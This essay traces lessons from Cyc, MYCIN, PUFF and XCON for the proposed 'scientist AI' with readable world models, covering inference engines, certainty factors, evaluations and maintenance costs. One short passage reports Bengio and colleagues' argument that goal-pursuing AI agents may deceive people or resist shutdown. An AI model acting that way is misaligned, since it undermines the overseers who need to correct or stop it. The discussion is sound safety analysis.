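# Lessons from Cyc and expert systems for readable world models

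## Hand-built knowledge bases and the scientist AI proposal

A knowledge-based system is a computer program that solves problems by reasoning over statements about the world, usually written by people in a formal language. Each statement is called an assertion, and together they form the program's knowledge base. Many of these programs were expert systems, which used rules supplied by human experts to work in one narrow field, such as reading lung tests or checking computer orders. Researchers built large numbers of them in the 1970s and 1980s. Cyc, which Douglas Lenat and Mary Shepherd began in 1984, had the broader aim of covering the common sense that every expert has but textbooks leave out.

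*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) revived the idea of a machine whose knowledge consists of readable statements. It proposed a "scientist AI", a system that would explain observations and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals. The system's world model, the part that represents how the world works, would also consist of statements, but they would come from training instead of being written by people. The scientist AI is still a proposal, whereas hand-built systems have been tried and had many problems.

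### Four rules about leftovers

Suppose someone wants a program that gives advice on leftover food. Its knowledge base might hold four rules, a rule being an assertion of the form "if these conditions hold, conclude or do this":

1. If a dish contains mayonnaise, it contains raw egg.
2. If a dish contains raw egg, it is perishable.
3. If a dish is perishable and has stood out of the refrigerator for more than two hours, it is unsafe to eat.
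4. If a dish is unsafe to eat, throw it away.

It also holds two facts. The potato salad contains mayonnaise, and the potato salad has stood out for three hours.

A separate program, the inference engine, derives conclusions from the facts and rules. It can work forward from the facts. The first fact matches the condition of rule 1, so the engine adds the assertion that the salad contains raw egg. That matches rule 2, so the engine adds that the salad is perishable. Both conditions of rule 3 now hold, so the engine concludes that the salad is unsafe and applies rule 4, which produces the advice to throw it away. The engine then stops because no rule yields anything new.

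The engine can also work backward from a question. To answer "Is the potato salad unsafe to eat?", it searches for a rule that would conclude this and finds rule 3, which requires that the salad is perishable and has stood out for more than two hours. Rule 2 concludes that the salad is perishable if it contains raw egg, and rule 1 concludes that it contains raw egg if it contains mayonnaise. The mayonnaise and the standing time are both among the facts, so the answer is yes. If the standing time had been missing, the program could have printed a question to the user at that point. The engine never uses rule 4, and it would also skip any number of rules about unrelated subjects.

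Nothing in the engine is about food, so the same engine can serve another subject. *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) describes how his group at Stanford adapted MYCIN, a program for diagnosing infections, to interpret lung-function tests. They removed its rules about infectious diseases, put in 55 rules about lungs, and called the result PUFF. One rule is, roughly, that if the patient has at least mild obstruction of the airways and at least a mild defect in gas diffusion, and two measures of lung volume pass set thresholds, then there is strong evidence (0.9 on a scale to 1) of emphysema. The engineers worked out the rules with one lung specialist, using 100 cases and under 50 hours of the specialist's time. On 150 further cases, PUFF agreed with expert diagnoses about 90 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the disease and on how close a match counted as agreement.

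The third part of such a system is its ontology, the list of kinds of things and relations that the knowledge base can represent. The leftovers program's ontology includes dishes, ingredients and hours; a dish can contain an ingredient and can be left out for some number of hours. It doesn't include temperature, so no rule can use temperature until someone adds it. Lenat (1995) described this part of the work on Cyc as the search for "categories and attributes with which to carve up the world". The people who choose these categories and attributes determine what later rules can express.

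### What people hoped to gain

A cook who has never programmed can read rule 1 and object to it. Rules like this were attractive mostly because a person could read, check and correct each one without touching the rest. Feigenbaum made this a design principle. In his view, a rule should be small enough to understand and large enough to mean something to a specialist, so that engineers could add, remove or change rules freely.

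Ordinary software also contains knowledge. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, gave the example of a payroll program, which contains a good deal of knowledge about taxes, but only as instructions for computing pay. An employee can't use it to find out how two more deductions would change their tax bill unless a programmer recodes the same knowledge for that purpose. If the tax rules were in a knowledge base, one set of assertions could be used for both payroll and tax advice.

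Readable rules also produce readable explanations, because the engine can print, in order, the rules it used to reach its answer. Feigenbaum thought these explanations were important. He argued that if a program cannot explain its activity, people will reasonably ask who is in control of it.

Worden (2026) expresses the same hope in *AI and World Models*, now as an improvement on neural networks. He argues that no one can form a workable theory of what billions of connection weights do, so an engineer learns nothing from a passed test about the next, slightly different case. He concludes that a world model meant to keep an AI system safe must be either symbolic or conventional software. But one of his own examples raises a problem for that remedy. He imagines a program that multiplies by looking up answers in an enormous, unstructured table of multiplication facts. Even after it passes 120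 tests, Worden says, no one should trust it on the next sum, because the only theory of the program is the table itself, which is too big to grasp. Yet every line of that table is readable. Someone can check that seven eights are fifty-six and still have no idea what is on the other lines. Being able to read each statement is much less useful when there are too many to read and they do not follow from something shorter.

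### Three ways to fail

The oldest complaint about hand-built knowledge bases is that putting knowledge into them takes so much time and skill. A knowledge engineer does this work, a title Feigenbaum shortened from Donald Michie's "epistemological engineering". She questions an expert, writes down rules, runs them on cases, shows the expert the mistakes and starts again. Feigenbaum thought this was slow because experts know more than they realize. They can diagnose a patient but cannot recite how, so the engineer has to draw out the rules by asking about many specific cases. He called acquiring knowledge of a field "the bottleneck problem in the building of applications-oriented intelligent agents". Later writers use the term "knowledge acquisition bottleneck" to mean that the time and skill needed to put knowledge in limit what a system can do.

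Even this account is optimistic in assuming that the knowledge is there to extract. Stefik and Conway (1982) noted in *Towards the Principled Engineering of Knowledge* that the usual method assumes an expert who has the knowledge and can articulate it to an engineer. They could not take this for granted in their own work on methods for designing computer chips.

Another problem is brittleness, which is confident failure on cases that the builders of a knowledge base did not foresee. Suppose the potato salad is taken to a picnic in January, at ten degrees below freezing. After three hours on the table it is colder than it would have been in the refrigerator, but the program still outputs the recommendation to throw it away, with the same confidence as in July. Rule 3 works in a kitchen, but nothing in the knowledge base records that it was written for kitchens. Bobrow and colleagues observed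 that real expert systems often had the same gap, with no record of where their explicit knowledge stopped applying.

Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, named brittleness and the manpower required as the two major limitations in building large software. *Common Sense Reasoning*, a later account of the Cyc project, illustrates brittleness with a program for skin diseases whose rules are useless on any object outside that field. It blames the lack of general knowledge of the most banal sort, such as that water makes things wet or that inanimate objects don't get diseases. Cyc was in effect a very long test of this hypothesis. In the picnic case, the missing knowledge is that cold preserves food. Besides adding that statement, someone would have to give the ontology a notion of temperature and rewrite rule 3 so that the new statement affected the conclusion.

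Maintenance is the work of keeping a knowledge base correct after it is built. Even a correct edit can make the program worse. Suppose the cook does object to rule 1, because mayonnaise from a shop normally contains pasteurised egg. She is right, and the engineer deletes the rule. Now the program no longer classes the potato salad as perishable, so it gives no warning when a bowl of it is left in the July sun all afternoon. Cooked potatoes spoil as well, but no one had written that down, because the false rule about eggs happened to give the right answer.

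Anyone can foresee this with four rules, but it is much harder with thousands. Bobrow and colleagues reported that XCON, which configured orders for computers, was still expensive to maintain although its rules were supposed to make changes easy. They also thought it was well worth the money. The same problem arose on a small scale while PUFF was being built. Feigenbaum recalled that the specialist was sometimes surprised and frustrated by wrong diagnoses that followed logically from the rules collected so far. He added the important caveat that rules can be independent of one another only if the knowledge of the field comes in independent pieces.

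### The scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues argue that AI agents, systems that pursue goals by acting in the world, may come to deceive people or resist being switched off, because both are useful for almost any goal. They propose instead a machine with no persistent goals and no built-in awareness of its own situation. Scientists could use it for research, and it could estimate the harm in an action that another AI system proposes.

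It has two components. The world model takes in observations and produces explanatory theories with a probability for each; this set of probabilities, after the evidence has had its say, is the posterior. The inference machine takes a question *X* and a possible answer *Y*, and returns the probability of *Y* given *X*. For a theory *T* and data *D*, the posterior follows Bayes' rule:

$$P(T \mid D) \propto P(D \mid T)\,P(T)$$

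The first factor on the right measures how well the theory predicts the data. The second, the prior, favours short theories because it falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to write the theory down.

The following example uses invented numbers. Several people are ill after a picnic, and all of them ate the potato salad. One theory is that the salad had spoiled, and another is that a virus was going round. The two theories are equally long, so their priors are equal. The observed pattern of illness has probability 0.6 if the salad had spoiled and 0.2 if there was a virus. If no other theory is considered, the posterior is 0.75 for the salad and 0.25 for the virus. Suppose the next person to eat from the bowl has a 0.8 chance of falling ill under the salad theory and a 0.1 chance under the virus theory. The overall probability that this person falls ill is then 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25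 × 0.1, or 0.625. If the virus theory had needed one more bit to write down, its prior would have been half as large, and the posterior for the salad theory would have been about 0.86. The leftovers program cannot do this, because it either has rule 3 or lacks it and cannot use two rival explanations together to make a prediction.

Bengio and colleagues list three properties that the design should have:

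1. Theories and questions take the form of logical statements, in natural language or a formal one, and the statements in a theory form a causal model, meaning that they say what brings about what.
2. Every question has a single correct probability according to the world model. It is what perfect training would yield, and the actual outputs approximate it.
3. Explanations can include things that no one observed, such as the state of the salad at noon, and the system can give probabilities for these too.

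The proposal assigns probabilities to statements because Bengio and colleagues want the probability of an event, separate from the probability that someone would describe it in certain words. Today's language models already produce fluent explanations, but their native probabilities attach to words, so a model has separate probabilities for "The salad has gone off" and "the potato salad is spoiled" even when both report the same event. Using statements also makes it possible to compute the probability that a whole argument is true: multiply the probability of the first step by the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Multiplying word probabilities gives only the probability of the text. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded, gives an example in which the input is the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and the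 output is 0.05, the probability of rain that day. Bengio gave another reason in a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*: if the system expresses unobserved causes in natural language, people can interpret them.

The design has since changed. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a "vast set" of true-or-false variables, each named by a statement in natural language. A neural network called the Predictor estimates their probabilities, and a second component, the Explainer, proposes unobserved statements that bear on a question. The training data separate what someone measured from what someone claimed, so the label on a mayonnaise jar would count as evidence that the manufacturer says the egg is pasteurised. The paper sets out requirements for this sorting step but no finished algorithm. Unlike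 the older systems, this one gets its probabilities from a trained network, so the cook has no list in which to find the faulty line and cross it out.

Neither version has a knowledge engineer, and some old evidence suggests that this can help. Feigenbaum made his remark about the bottleneck while explaining why his group had built Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules about how molecules break apart in a mass spectrometer, an instrument used to identify compounds. The program interpreted measurements of known molecules as particular broken bonds, generated candidate rules from the general to the specific, and then used counterexamples to prune and merge them. Some of its rule sets rivalled those that experts had supplied. For one family of complex molecules, it found rules that chemists had not yet worked out, and a chemistry journal published them. The field was very narrow, and people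 had already fixed the vocabulary of atoms and bonds used in the rules, but no expert had to dictate the rules themselves.

Other difficulties seem likely to remain whoever writes the statements. *Latent Coherence* (2026) notes that a predictor can answer a question directly or by averaging over possible explanations, and that the laws of probability require the two answers to agree. In the picnic case, a system that gave 0.625 by averaging over the two theories and 0.4 when asked directly would be contradicting itself, and its advice would depend on how someone happened to break up the question. This problem comes from having many statements that bear on one another. The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues describes the quick answers of a neural network as "potentially incoherent and brittle out of distribution" (on cases unlike the training data), using the old word for the failures of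 expert systems, "brittle". Its intended remedy is averaging over explanations.

The history of hand-built knowledge bases is relevant to the scientist AI only to the extent that we can tell whether each failure came from having people write the statements or from the statements themselves.

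## MYCIN: readable medical rules that left out their reasons

MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on infections and that Feigenbaum's group later adapted to make PUFF, achieved much of what people hoped for from readable rules. Its advice was good, a doctor could read any rule in English, and the program could show the rules behind each question it asked and each conclusion it reached. But when one of its developers tried to teach medical students from the rules, the developer found that they left out much of what the experts understood.

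### How the program chose a drug

Edward Shortliffe, Bruce Buchanan and others at Stanford built MYCIN in the 1970s to help doctors choose antibiotics for bacteremia (bacteria in the blood) and later for meningitis (infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord). Doctors often have to start treatment before the laboratory has identified the organism, so the program had to work with incomplete and uncertain information. Its knowledge base grew from 200 rules in 1975 to almost 500 by 1978, according to Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System*.

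Rule 36 is typical. With the laboratory shorthand spelled out, it is:

If the organism

1. is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test),
2. is rod-shaped, and
3. grows only without oxygen,

then there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is *Bacteroides*.

MYCIN stored each rule as code in the programming language LISP. Nearly all the rules used the same small set of test functions, and each function had a pattern for an English phrase, so the program could translate any rule into English automatically.

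MYCIN worked backward from a goal, as the leftovers program did when it answered a question. To recommend a drug, it needed the identities of the organisms that required treatment, so it tried rule 36, which depended on an organism's stain, shape and response to oxygen. If neither the other rules nor the doctor could supply one of these, it skipped the rule. Because few rules were certain, it tried all the relevant ones and combined their results instead of stopping at the first that succeeded.

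A doctor could type WHY instead of answering one of MYCIN's questions. In an example from van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, the program asks whether the laboratory added penicillinase, an enzyme that breaks down penicillin, to a blood culture. Typing WHY displays the rule being tested, under which adding penicillinase is weak evidence (0.4) that the organism is only a contaminant. A second WHY displays the rule that needs this result, under which a non-contaminant organism from a sterile source is strong evidence (0.9) of significant disease. A third displays the rule that such organisms require therapy. The HOW command displayed the support for a conclusion MYCIN had already reached. In the same session, it shows that rule 84 identified the organism as group A streptococcus with a strength of only 0.29.

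### Certainty factors

These numbers are certainty factors, which run from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* recounts that the builders first tried to treat them as probabilities and gradually gave that up. Heckerman, in *The Certainty Factor Model*, recalls that many AI researchers of the time doubted that probability theory was practical for such programs. With certainty factors, an expert could assign a number to one rule without thinking about the other rules.

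A rule's combined conditions are only as certain as the least certain one. Suppose the laboratory is sure of the stain and the shape, but its certainty that the organism grows only without oxygen is 0.5. Rule 36 then supports *Bacteroides* with a certainty of 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3.

When two rules support the same conclusion, the program combines their certainty factors:

$$CF = CF_1 + CF_2(1 - CF_1)$$

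If one rule supports a conclusion with certainty 0.6 and another supports it with certainty 0.5, the combined certainty is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.8. The first rule falls 0.4 short of full certainty, and the second adds half of that 0.4. The order of the rules doesn't affect the result, and no number of uncertain rules can add up to full certainty.

The formula gives both rules full credit even if they rest on the same underlying evidence. Shortliffe himself came to prefer Bayesian networks, which use probabilities to represent the dependence between variables. *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, which he wrote with Heckerman, argues that these networks overcome many of the limitations of certainty factors.

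### Better marks than the specialists

Shortliffe's group had already evaluated MYCIN twice on bacteremia, and the judges approved of about 75 percent of its advice each time. The group found this result hard to interpret because the judges knew they were marking a computer, which may have made them stricter, and nobody knew how a human expert would have scored. *The Problem of Evaluation* explains that the group therefore designed a third study in which the judges would not know whose advice they were reading.

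For *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), a physician who did not know MYCIN's methods selected ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital. MYCIN, five Stanford infectious disease specialists, a postdoctoral fellow in the same field, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The treatment the patients had actually received made a tenth set of prescriptions. Eight outside specialists judged the 100 prescriptions without knowing that one of the prescribers was a program. A prescription counted as acceptable if a judge considered it equivalent to their own choice or a reasonable alternative.

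| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases in which most judges accepted the treatment, out of 10 | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated Stanford specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
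| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The five Stanford specialists averaged 55.5 percent. MYCIN came first, but it beat the best of them by only two ratings out of 80, on only ten cases. It is safer to conclude that MYCIN was about as good as the specialists at this task than that it was better. Its 65 percent also looks less poor given how much the judges disagreed. In one case, MYCIN chose penicillin alone. Four judges had made the same choice, but the other four wanted a second drug as well and rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable.

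No hospital ever used MYCIN routinely, for reasons other than the quality of its advice. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, the builders' own account, explains that most doctors seemed satisfied with how they already chose antibiotics. To consult MYCIN, a doctor would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to a long series of questions. Many of the answers were laboratory results already stored on other Stanford computers. A session could take 30 minutes or even an hour when the machine was busy. Two of the medical experts were also leaving Stanford, money for extending the knowledge base was hard to find, and the researchers had become more interested in the design problems MYCIN had exposed. They stopped active work on it in late 1978. Within five years its knowledge was badly out of date, partly because a new generation of antibiotics had changed the treatment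 of several common infections.

In the group's 1980 survey, doctors rated the ability to explain reasoning as the most important requirement for a program that gives medical advice. MYCIN could print its rules on demand, but this turned out to explain rather little.

### The tetracycline rule

William Clancey joined the project in January 1975. A few months later he wrote an essay on why he found one short rule so difficult: "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalled that he knew what all the words meant but could not understand why the rule was correct. (The notes give the age as 7. Nothing in either version would help a reader decide between the two.)

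Clancey returned to the problem while building GUIDON, a program to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. The plan seemed straightforward because the rules came from experts and were in readable English. His 1983 analysis, reprinted as *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, supplies the steps missing from the tetracycline rule. The drug collects in a child's developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, and people consider blackened teeth a harm worth avoiding. None of this was in the knowledge base, so the WHY command could not retrieve it. The command only found the rule that needed a piece of information and the conclusion that rule would support.

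If a child has an infection that might kill her, a doctor who knows that tetracycline discolours children's teeth can decide that treating the infection matters more and prescribe the drug anyway. Someone who has only the rule, without the reason, can read it easily but can't tell whether tetracycline would stain the child's teeth or stop her heart, and so can't judge when to break the rule.

Knowing the reasons behind a rule also helps when circumstances change. *Coccidioides*, a fungus that can cause meningitis, once appeared unexpectedly in the San Francisco Bay Area. Doctors associated it with travel to the San Joaquin Valley, but unusual winds had carried it to patients who hadn't been there. Clancey argued that an expert could work this out by understanding how the disease reaches people, even though the usual association with travel had failed. MYCIN had only associations like the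 one with travel. Bobrow and colleagues similarly called it "shallow" because it had no model of how diseases cause symptoms or how treatments work.

Like the tetracycline rule, other MYCIN rules left out their reasons. Wallis and Shortliffe noted that a rule for combining carbenicillin with an aminoglycoside left out the fact that the two antibiotics work better together against serious *Pseudomonas* infections. Clancey found that nothing in the knowledge base even stated that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

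The experts themselves often didn't have the reasons ready. When Clancey's group asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, many could not, or gave slow and tentative answers. The steps by which tetracycline blackens teeth are the same for every child, so a practising doctor doesn't need to go through them each time. MYCIN also scored well without the reasons. A program that learned its rules from patient records could leave them out just as easily, because the association alone is enough to get ordinary cases right.

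### Strategy in the order of the conditions

Clancey found another kind of missing knowledge in rule 535, which in slightly shortened form is:

If

1. the infection is meningitis,
2. there is only circumstantial evidence about the organism,
3. the meningitis is bacterial,
4. the patient is over 17, and
5. the patient is an alcoholic,

then there is evidence that the organism is *Diplococcus pneumoniae* (0.3) or *E. coli* (0.2).

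The order of these five conditions doesn't affect the rule's logic, because all of them must hold. But it does affect the consultation, because the engine tested them from top to bottom, and each test could start a search or a question. The first three make the program establish that there is meningitis before it asks whether the meningitis is bacterial, and only then look for particular bacteria. The age condition stops it from asking whether a small child drinks. Sorting the conditions alphabetically would preserve the logic but make the consultation worse. Only the condition about alcoholism is evidence for the organisms in the conclusion, yet all five have the same form, and nothing marks the difference.

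Rule writers chose the order of conditions within a rule on purpose, but the engine tried whole rules in numerical order, which was just the order in which people had entered them. A student watching a consultation could not tell the two kinds of ordering apart. In one session the program asked about surgery, neurosurgery, crowded living conditions, alcoholism and then infections caught in hospital. Neurosurgery came after surgery because there is no point in asking about it if the patient has had no surgery, but crowding came before alcoholism only because of the rule numbers. A student who tried to learn a method of diagnosis from this sequence would have learned some medicine, but also some ordering that had no medical basis.

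Even the certainty factors were harder to interpret than they looked. Clancey found that in causal rules they usually combined the strength of the evidence with the importance of considering the diagnosis. A low number could belong to an organism that was unlikely but too dangerous to ignore. The term "significance" also came to mean both evidence of infection and the absence of contamination in a culture. This didn't hurt the program's performance, but it made the rules harder to understand and change.

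Clancey and Reed Letsinger separated what MYCIN's rules had mixed together. Their new system, NEOMYCIN, reorganised this knowledge, with an explicit classification of diseases and general rules of strategy, such as "If there are unusual causes, then pursue them." The work took many hours with the people who had written the rules, who had to help work out what their own rules were for. Clancey also wrote a program that explained MYCIN's 40 rules for bacterial meningitis by relating each one to the usual course of an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies there and causes symptoms. Its explanation of the alcoholism rule was that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and also weakens the patient's defences.

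But a knowledge base can't contain every reason. The explanation of the tetracycline rule could continue into the chemistry of how the drug binds to bone, and someone has to decide where to stop. Reasoning through causes is also a slow way to diagnose, partly because many of the steps are unobservable. Clancey thought doctors mostly use causal knowledge to make sense of something odd or to check a diagnosis they have already made. By 1993 he no longer regarded a justification as an objective record of why a rule is true. He preferred a record of what had gone wrong with the previous version, to help the next person who had to change the rule.

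### A car with measles

MYCIN's rules did include some common sense. One rule was "If the patient is male, then the patient is not pregnant", and the age condition in rule 535 served a similar purpose. Each prevented one silly question that somebody had anticipated.

The best-known examples of what happens when a program's builders overlook something come from programs other than MYCIN. Lenat and Guha described them in a 1990 book about Cyc, and *Common Sense Reasoning* repeats them. In one, a program approves a car loan for an 18-year-old whose application lists twenty years in the same job. Its rule about steady employment may have been sensible. A human clerk would suspect a typing error, but the program had no rule that compared the length of a job with the applicant's age.

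In the other example, a user runs a program for diagnosing skin diseases and describes a 1969 Chevrolet as the patient. The body has reddish-brown spots, with no more on the trunk than elsewhere, and the program diagnoses measles. *Common Sense Reasoning* names neither program, so these stories illustrate brittleness but don't show how common it was.

Even if the measles rule had included its missing reason, that measles infects living people, the program would still have needed the fact that a Chevrolet is not alive. Lenat wanted Cyc to supply facts of this sort.

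## XCON: the cost of keeping thousands of rules up to date

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a computer manufacturer, used XCON routinely from 1980 to check customers' orders and plan how to assemble them. MYCIN's outdated knowledge did no harm because no hospital relied on the program, but DEC relied on XCON while the company's products kept changing.

### Ninety parts and no standard model

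DEC let customers choose the parts of a computer individually, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. A typical order for its VAX-11/780 listed about 90 components from a range of 420, including cabinets, disk drives, circuit boards and cables. About one order in five lacked something the machine needed. Technical editors had to find what was missing and write assembly instructions.

The constraints were many and specific. A master tape drive could control at most seven others. All the boards in a backplane, the frame that boards plug into, had to draw power from the same regulators without exceeding the regulators' limits. Much of this knowledge existed only in the heads of the people who did the work.

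DEC had tried several times to automate configuration with conventional programs and failed. In December 1978 John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University took on the job with a rule-based program, which he called R1 and DEC called XCON, for "expert configurer". The program kept facts about components, about eight for each, separate from the rules for combining them (McDermott 1980, *R1*). By 1980 it had 772 rules, but only 480 concerned configuration. The rest handled chores such as counting parts and printing diagrams.

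### Two rules for one power supply

McDermott wrote R1 in a rule language called OPS4 and moved it to the next version, OPS5, in 1980. Both versions keep a working memory, a temporary store that holds the facts of the current case. In R1 these were descriptions of the parts ordered, the pieces of the configuration finished so far and the name of the current subtask. The inference engine then repeats a cycle:

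1. Match: find every rule whose conditions hold, together with the items in working memory that satisfy them.
2. Select: choose one of these matches.
3. Act: carry out the rule's actions, which usually add, change or delete items in working memory.

The cycle ends when no rule matches or a rule tells the engine to stop. Unlike MYCIN, R1 worked forward, starting from the order.

The selection step, known as conflict resolution, matters because several rules match on almost every cycle. R1 relied heavily on a preference for special cases. If one match uses all the items that another uses and at least one more, the engine selects the larger match, on the assumption that someone wrote that rule for exactly this situation. The University of Hamburg's *Pattern-directed Inference Systems* lists other criteria engines can use, such as preferring the match with the newest data.

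Two of R1's rules for power supplies, simplified here, show the preference at work:

- **General rule.** If the current subtask is assigning power supplies, a module is in a known position in a cabinet, there is space for its power supply, and a power supply is available, then put the power supply in that space.
- **Adaptor rule.** If all of that holds, the module is a unibus adaptor, and an H7101 regulator is available, then put in both the power supply and the regulator.

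Suppose R1 has just placed a unibus adaptor, a board that connects printers and similar devices to the rest of the machine. Working memory also contains a space for the adaptor's power supply, an unused power supply and an unused H7101 regulator. Both rules match. The adaptor rule matches everything the general rule does plus the regulator, so the engine selects the adaptor rule and installs both parts. The power supply is now in use, so the general rule no longer matches it. Without the preference for the more specific rule, the engine might have fired the general rule and left the adaptor with no regulator. If the order includes no H7101, a third rule adds one, and the adaptor rule can then fire.

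This made exceptions convenient to write, because an engineer could add one as a separate rule and leave the general rule alone. It also suited the experts, who tended to describe their work as "do this, unless...".

R1 used the same preference to decide when a subtask was over. Each subtask had a rule that ended it, and that rule's only condition was that the subtask was under way. Every other rule in the subtask was more specific, so the ending rule fired only when no other rule could. This worked, but no rule stated that a subtask should end when its work was done. That behaviour resulted from the ending rule having fewer conditions than the others, much as part of MYCIN's strategy resulted from the order of conditions inside a rule.

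For most of the task, R1 never had to undo a decision. The exception was fitting boards into the limited space on the unibus, where it sometimes tried several arrangements. It configured an order in about 850 steps on average, not counting those that printed the results.

### From 250 rules to 6,200

The prototype took about three person-months and had about 250 rules. It handled simple orders correctly. In *The Formative Years*, his 1981 history of the project, McDermott recalled guessing that it had about half the knowledge it needed, when it actually had about a third. When he showed the experts its results on harder orders, they were baffled that it could make such mistakes. The missing conditions usually seemed obvious once stated, but the experts had not thought of them earlier, even though he had pressed them for exceptions. He typically fixed a mistake by copying the faulty rule and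 adding a condition to the copy.

Later counts come from *R1 And Beyond* (1985), by DEC employee Stephen Polit, and *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (1987), by Soloway, Bachant and Jensen.

| Time | Rules | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979, prototype | about 250 | McDermott |
| September 1979 | about 750 | McDermott |
| Mid-1980, after the rewrite in OPS5 | about 500 | McDermott |
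| December 1980 | about 850 | McDermott |
| When DEC's staff took over maintenance | about 1,000 | Polit |
| By 1985 | 2,500 | Polit |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Soloway and colleagues |

In 1980, McDermott and three colleagues rewrote R1 in OPS5, and the number of rules fell by a third even though the new program did more. They could have translated the old rules in a few weeks, but they spent about four person-months rethinking them, longer than the prototype had taken. Some of the old rules had tested for things that never needed testing, and in other places one general rule could replace several. McDermott concluded that adding knowledge piece by piece, which he thought unavoidable, leaves a knowledge base convoluted and hard for its maintainers to understand. He expected that R1 would need rewriting more than once.

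Some of R1's later growth came from new demands. R1 added any missing part to an incomplete order, which was one of the main reasons for building it. A factory manager then complained that this made the diagrams useless for assembly, because the factory built what it could from the parts ordered while someone telephoned the customer. The fix took about 50 rules. Designing the floor layout in the customer's room took another 100 rules, and handling special instructions from customers who ordered many similar machines took 100 more.

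### How often it was right

In late 1979 six experts checked R1's work on 50 orders and found 12 errors, most of them at a finer level of detail than human configurers worked out in advance. Over the next few months R1 configured over 300 more orders, and experts rejected nine of the configurations. From May to December 1980, staff in DEC's factories filed problem reports on about 40 percent of orders.

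The reports fell about evenly into five groups. Three were faults in R1's knowledge: wrong descriptions of components, wrong rules, and missing rules. The other two were errors in the order as typed in and misunderstandings by the person reporting. If each report concerned one problem, R1's knowledge was at fault in roughly 24 percent of orders. People at DEC had expected R1 to get at least 90 percent of orders right soon after the test.

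McDermott attributed this to R1 having still processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders. His figures from 20 sample orders support this explanation. About a third of the rules fired on every order and about a third never fired, so a test of that size could not reveal mistakes in those unused rules. But conditions had also changed since the first 300 orders. R1 had been rewritten and was being used at more factories and on more complicated orders, and McDermott did not separate the effects of these changes.

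Accuracy evidently improved later. *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a Middlesex University teaching page, reports that XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986, with 95 to 98 percent accuracy and estimated savings of $25 million a year. The savings figure is somewhat uncertain because it depends on what DEC would have done without the program. *Technology*, an article in Time, reported that XCON configured almost every DEC system and that for several years it was the only expert system in commercial use by which companies could judge the technology.

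### Half the rules every year

Soloway and colleagues reported that about half of XCON's 6,200 rules changed every year. That is about 12 rules every working day. They considered XCON's performance satisfactory but found the program increasingly hard to change.

Wright (1993) cites DEC's estimate that 40 to 50 percent of XCON's product knowledge changed each year. When DEC brought out a new disk drive, somebody had to record its voltage, its cables and where it could go. A conventional program or a printed manual would have needed the same update, so the high rate of change isn't in itself an argument against rules, although the form of the knowledge base affects how much work each change takes.

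Maintaining XCON took a lot of work. McDermott had brought the system through its validation test with less than one person-year of effort. By the end of 1980, DEC employed a group of 12 to look after it: a manager, three people to collect data on components, five to maintain and develop the program, and three to fit it into the company's procedures. The five maintainers each needed about three months to become proficient in OPS5. Polit recalled that the group needed about a year, and much help from Carnegie Mellon, before it could take over maintenance. DEC later set up a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship to train people for such work. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

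The rules were hard to maintain partly because they were hard to read. McDermott admitted that an OPS4 rule looked only remotely like its English equivalent. Anyone not fluent in OPS4, including the configuration experts whose knowledge the rules contained, needed a person to translate. OPS5 was easier to read, but the cook from the leftovers example probably still couldn't have corrected a rule written in it.

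### How far a change reaches

A set of 6,200 rules contains about 19.2 million pairs (6,200 × 6,199 / 2). In the great majority of these pairs, the two rules have nothing to do with each other. A rule about tape drives, for example, never competes with a rule about printing diagrams. If any two rules could interfere, no one could ever be sure that an edit was safe.

McDermott tried to estimate how closely R1's rules were connected by counting, for each rule, the different rules that could fire immediately before and after it. His condensed conference paper, also titled *R1*, gives an average of three before and three after, but his longer report makes clear that three was an assumption. In the 20 sample orders he counted about two of each. From the way R1 divided its rules into subtasks, he worked out that the true averages could not exceed ten before and eight after. If the average were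 still three at 6,200 rules, there would be 18,600 links from one rule to the next, about one for every thousand pairs of rules.

The count leaves out some of the interactions that matter most to a maintainer, including effects that appear many steps later. When R1 replaced a cable between two boxes with a longer one, the cable rule added ten feet to the recorded length of the unibus. Other rules used this length to decide whether the bus needed a repeater. In an order that McDermott traced, more than 70 steps separated a check on the cable from the next check on the repeater. If someone introduced a wrong length into the cable rule, the program could add a repeater that the machine didn't need, and an engineer would naturally start by examining the repeater rule, which was correct. The count misses this connection because neither rule fires directly after the other. McDermott said an exact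 count was practically impossible, in part because new items in working memory partially matched many rules in other subtasks.

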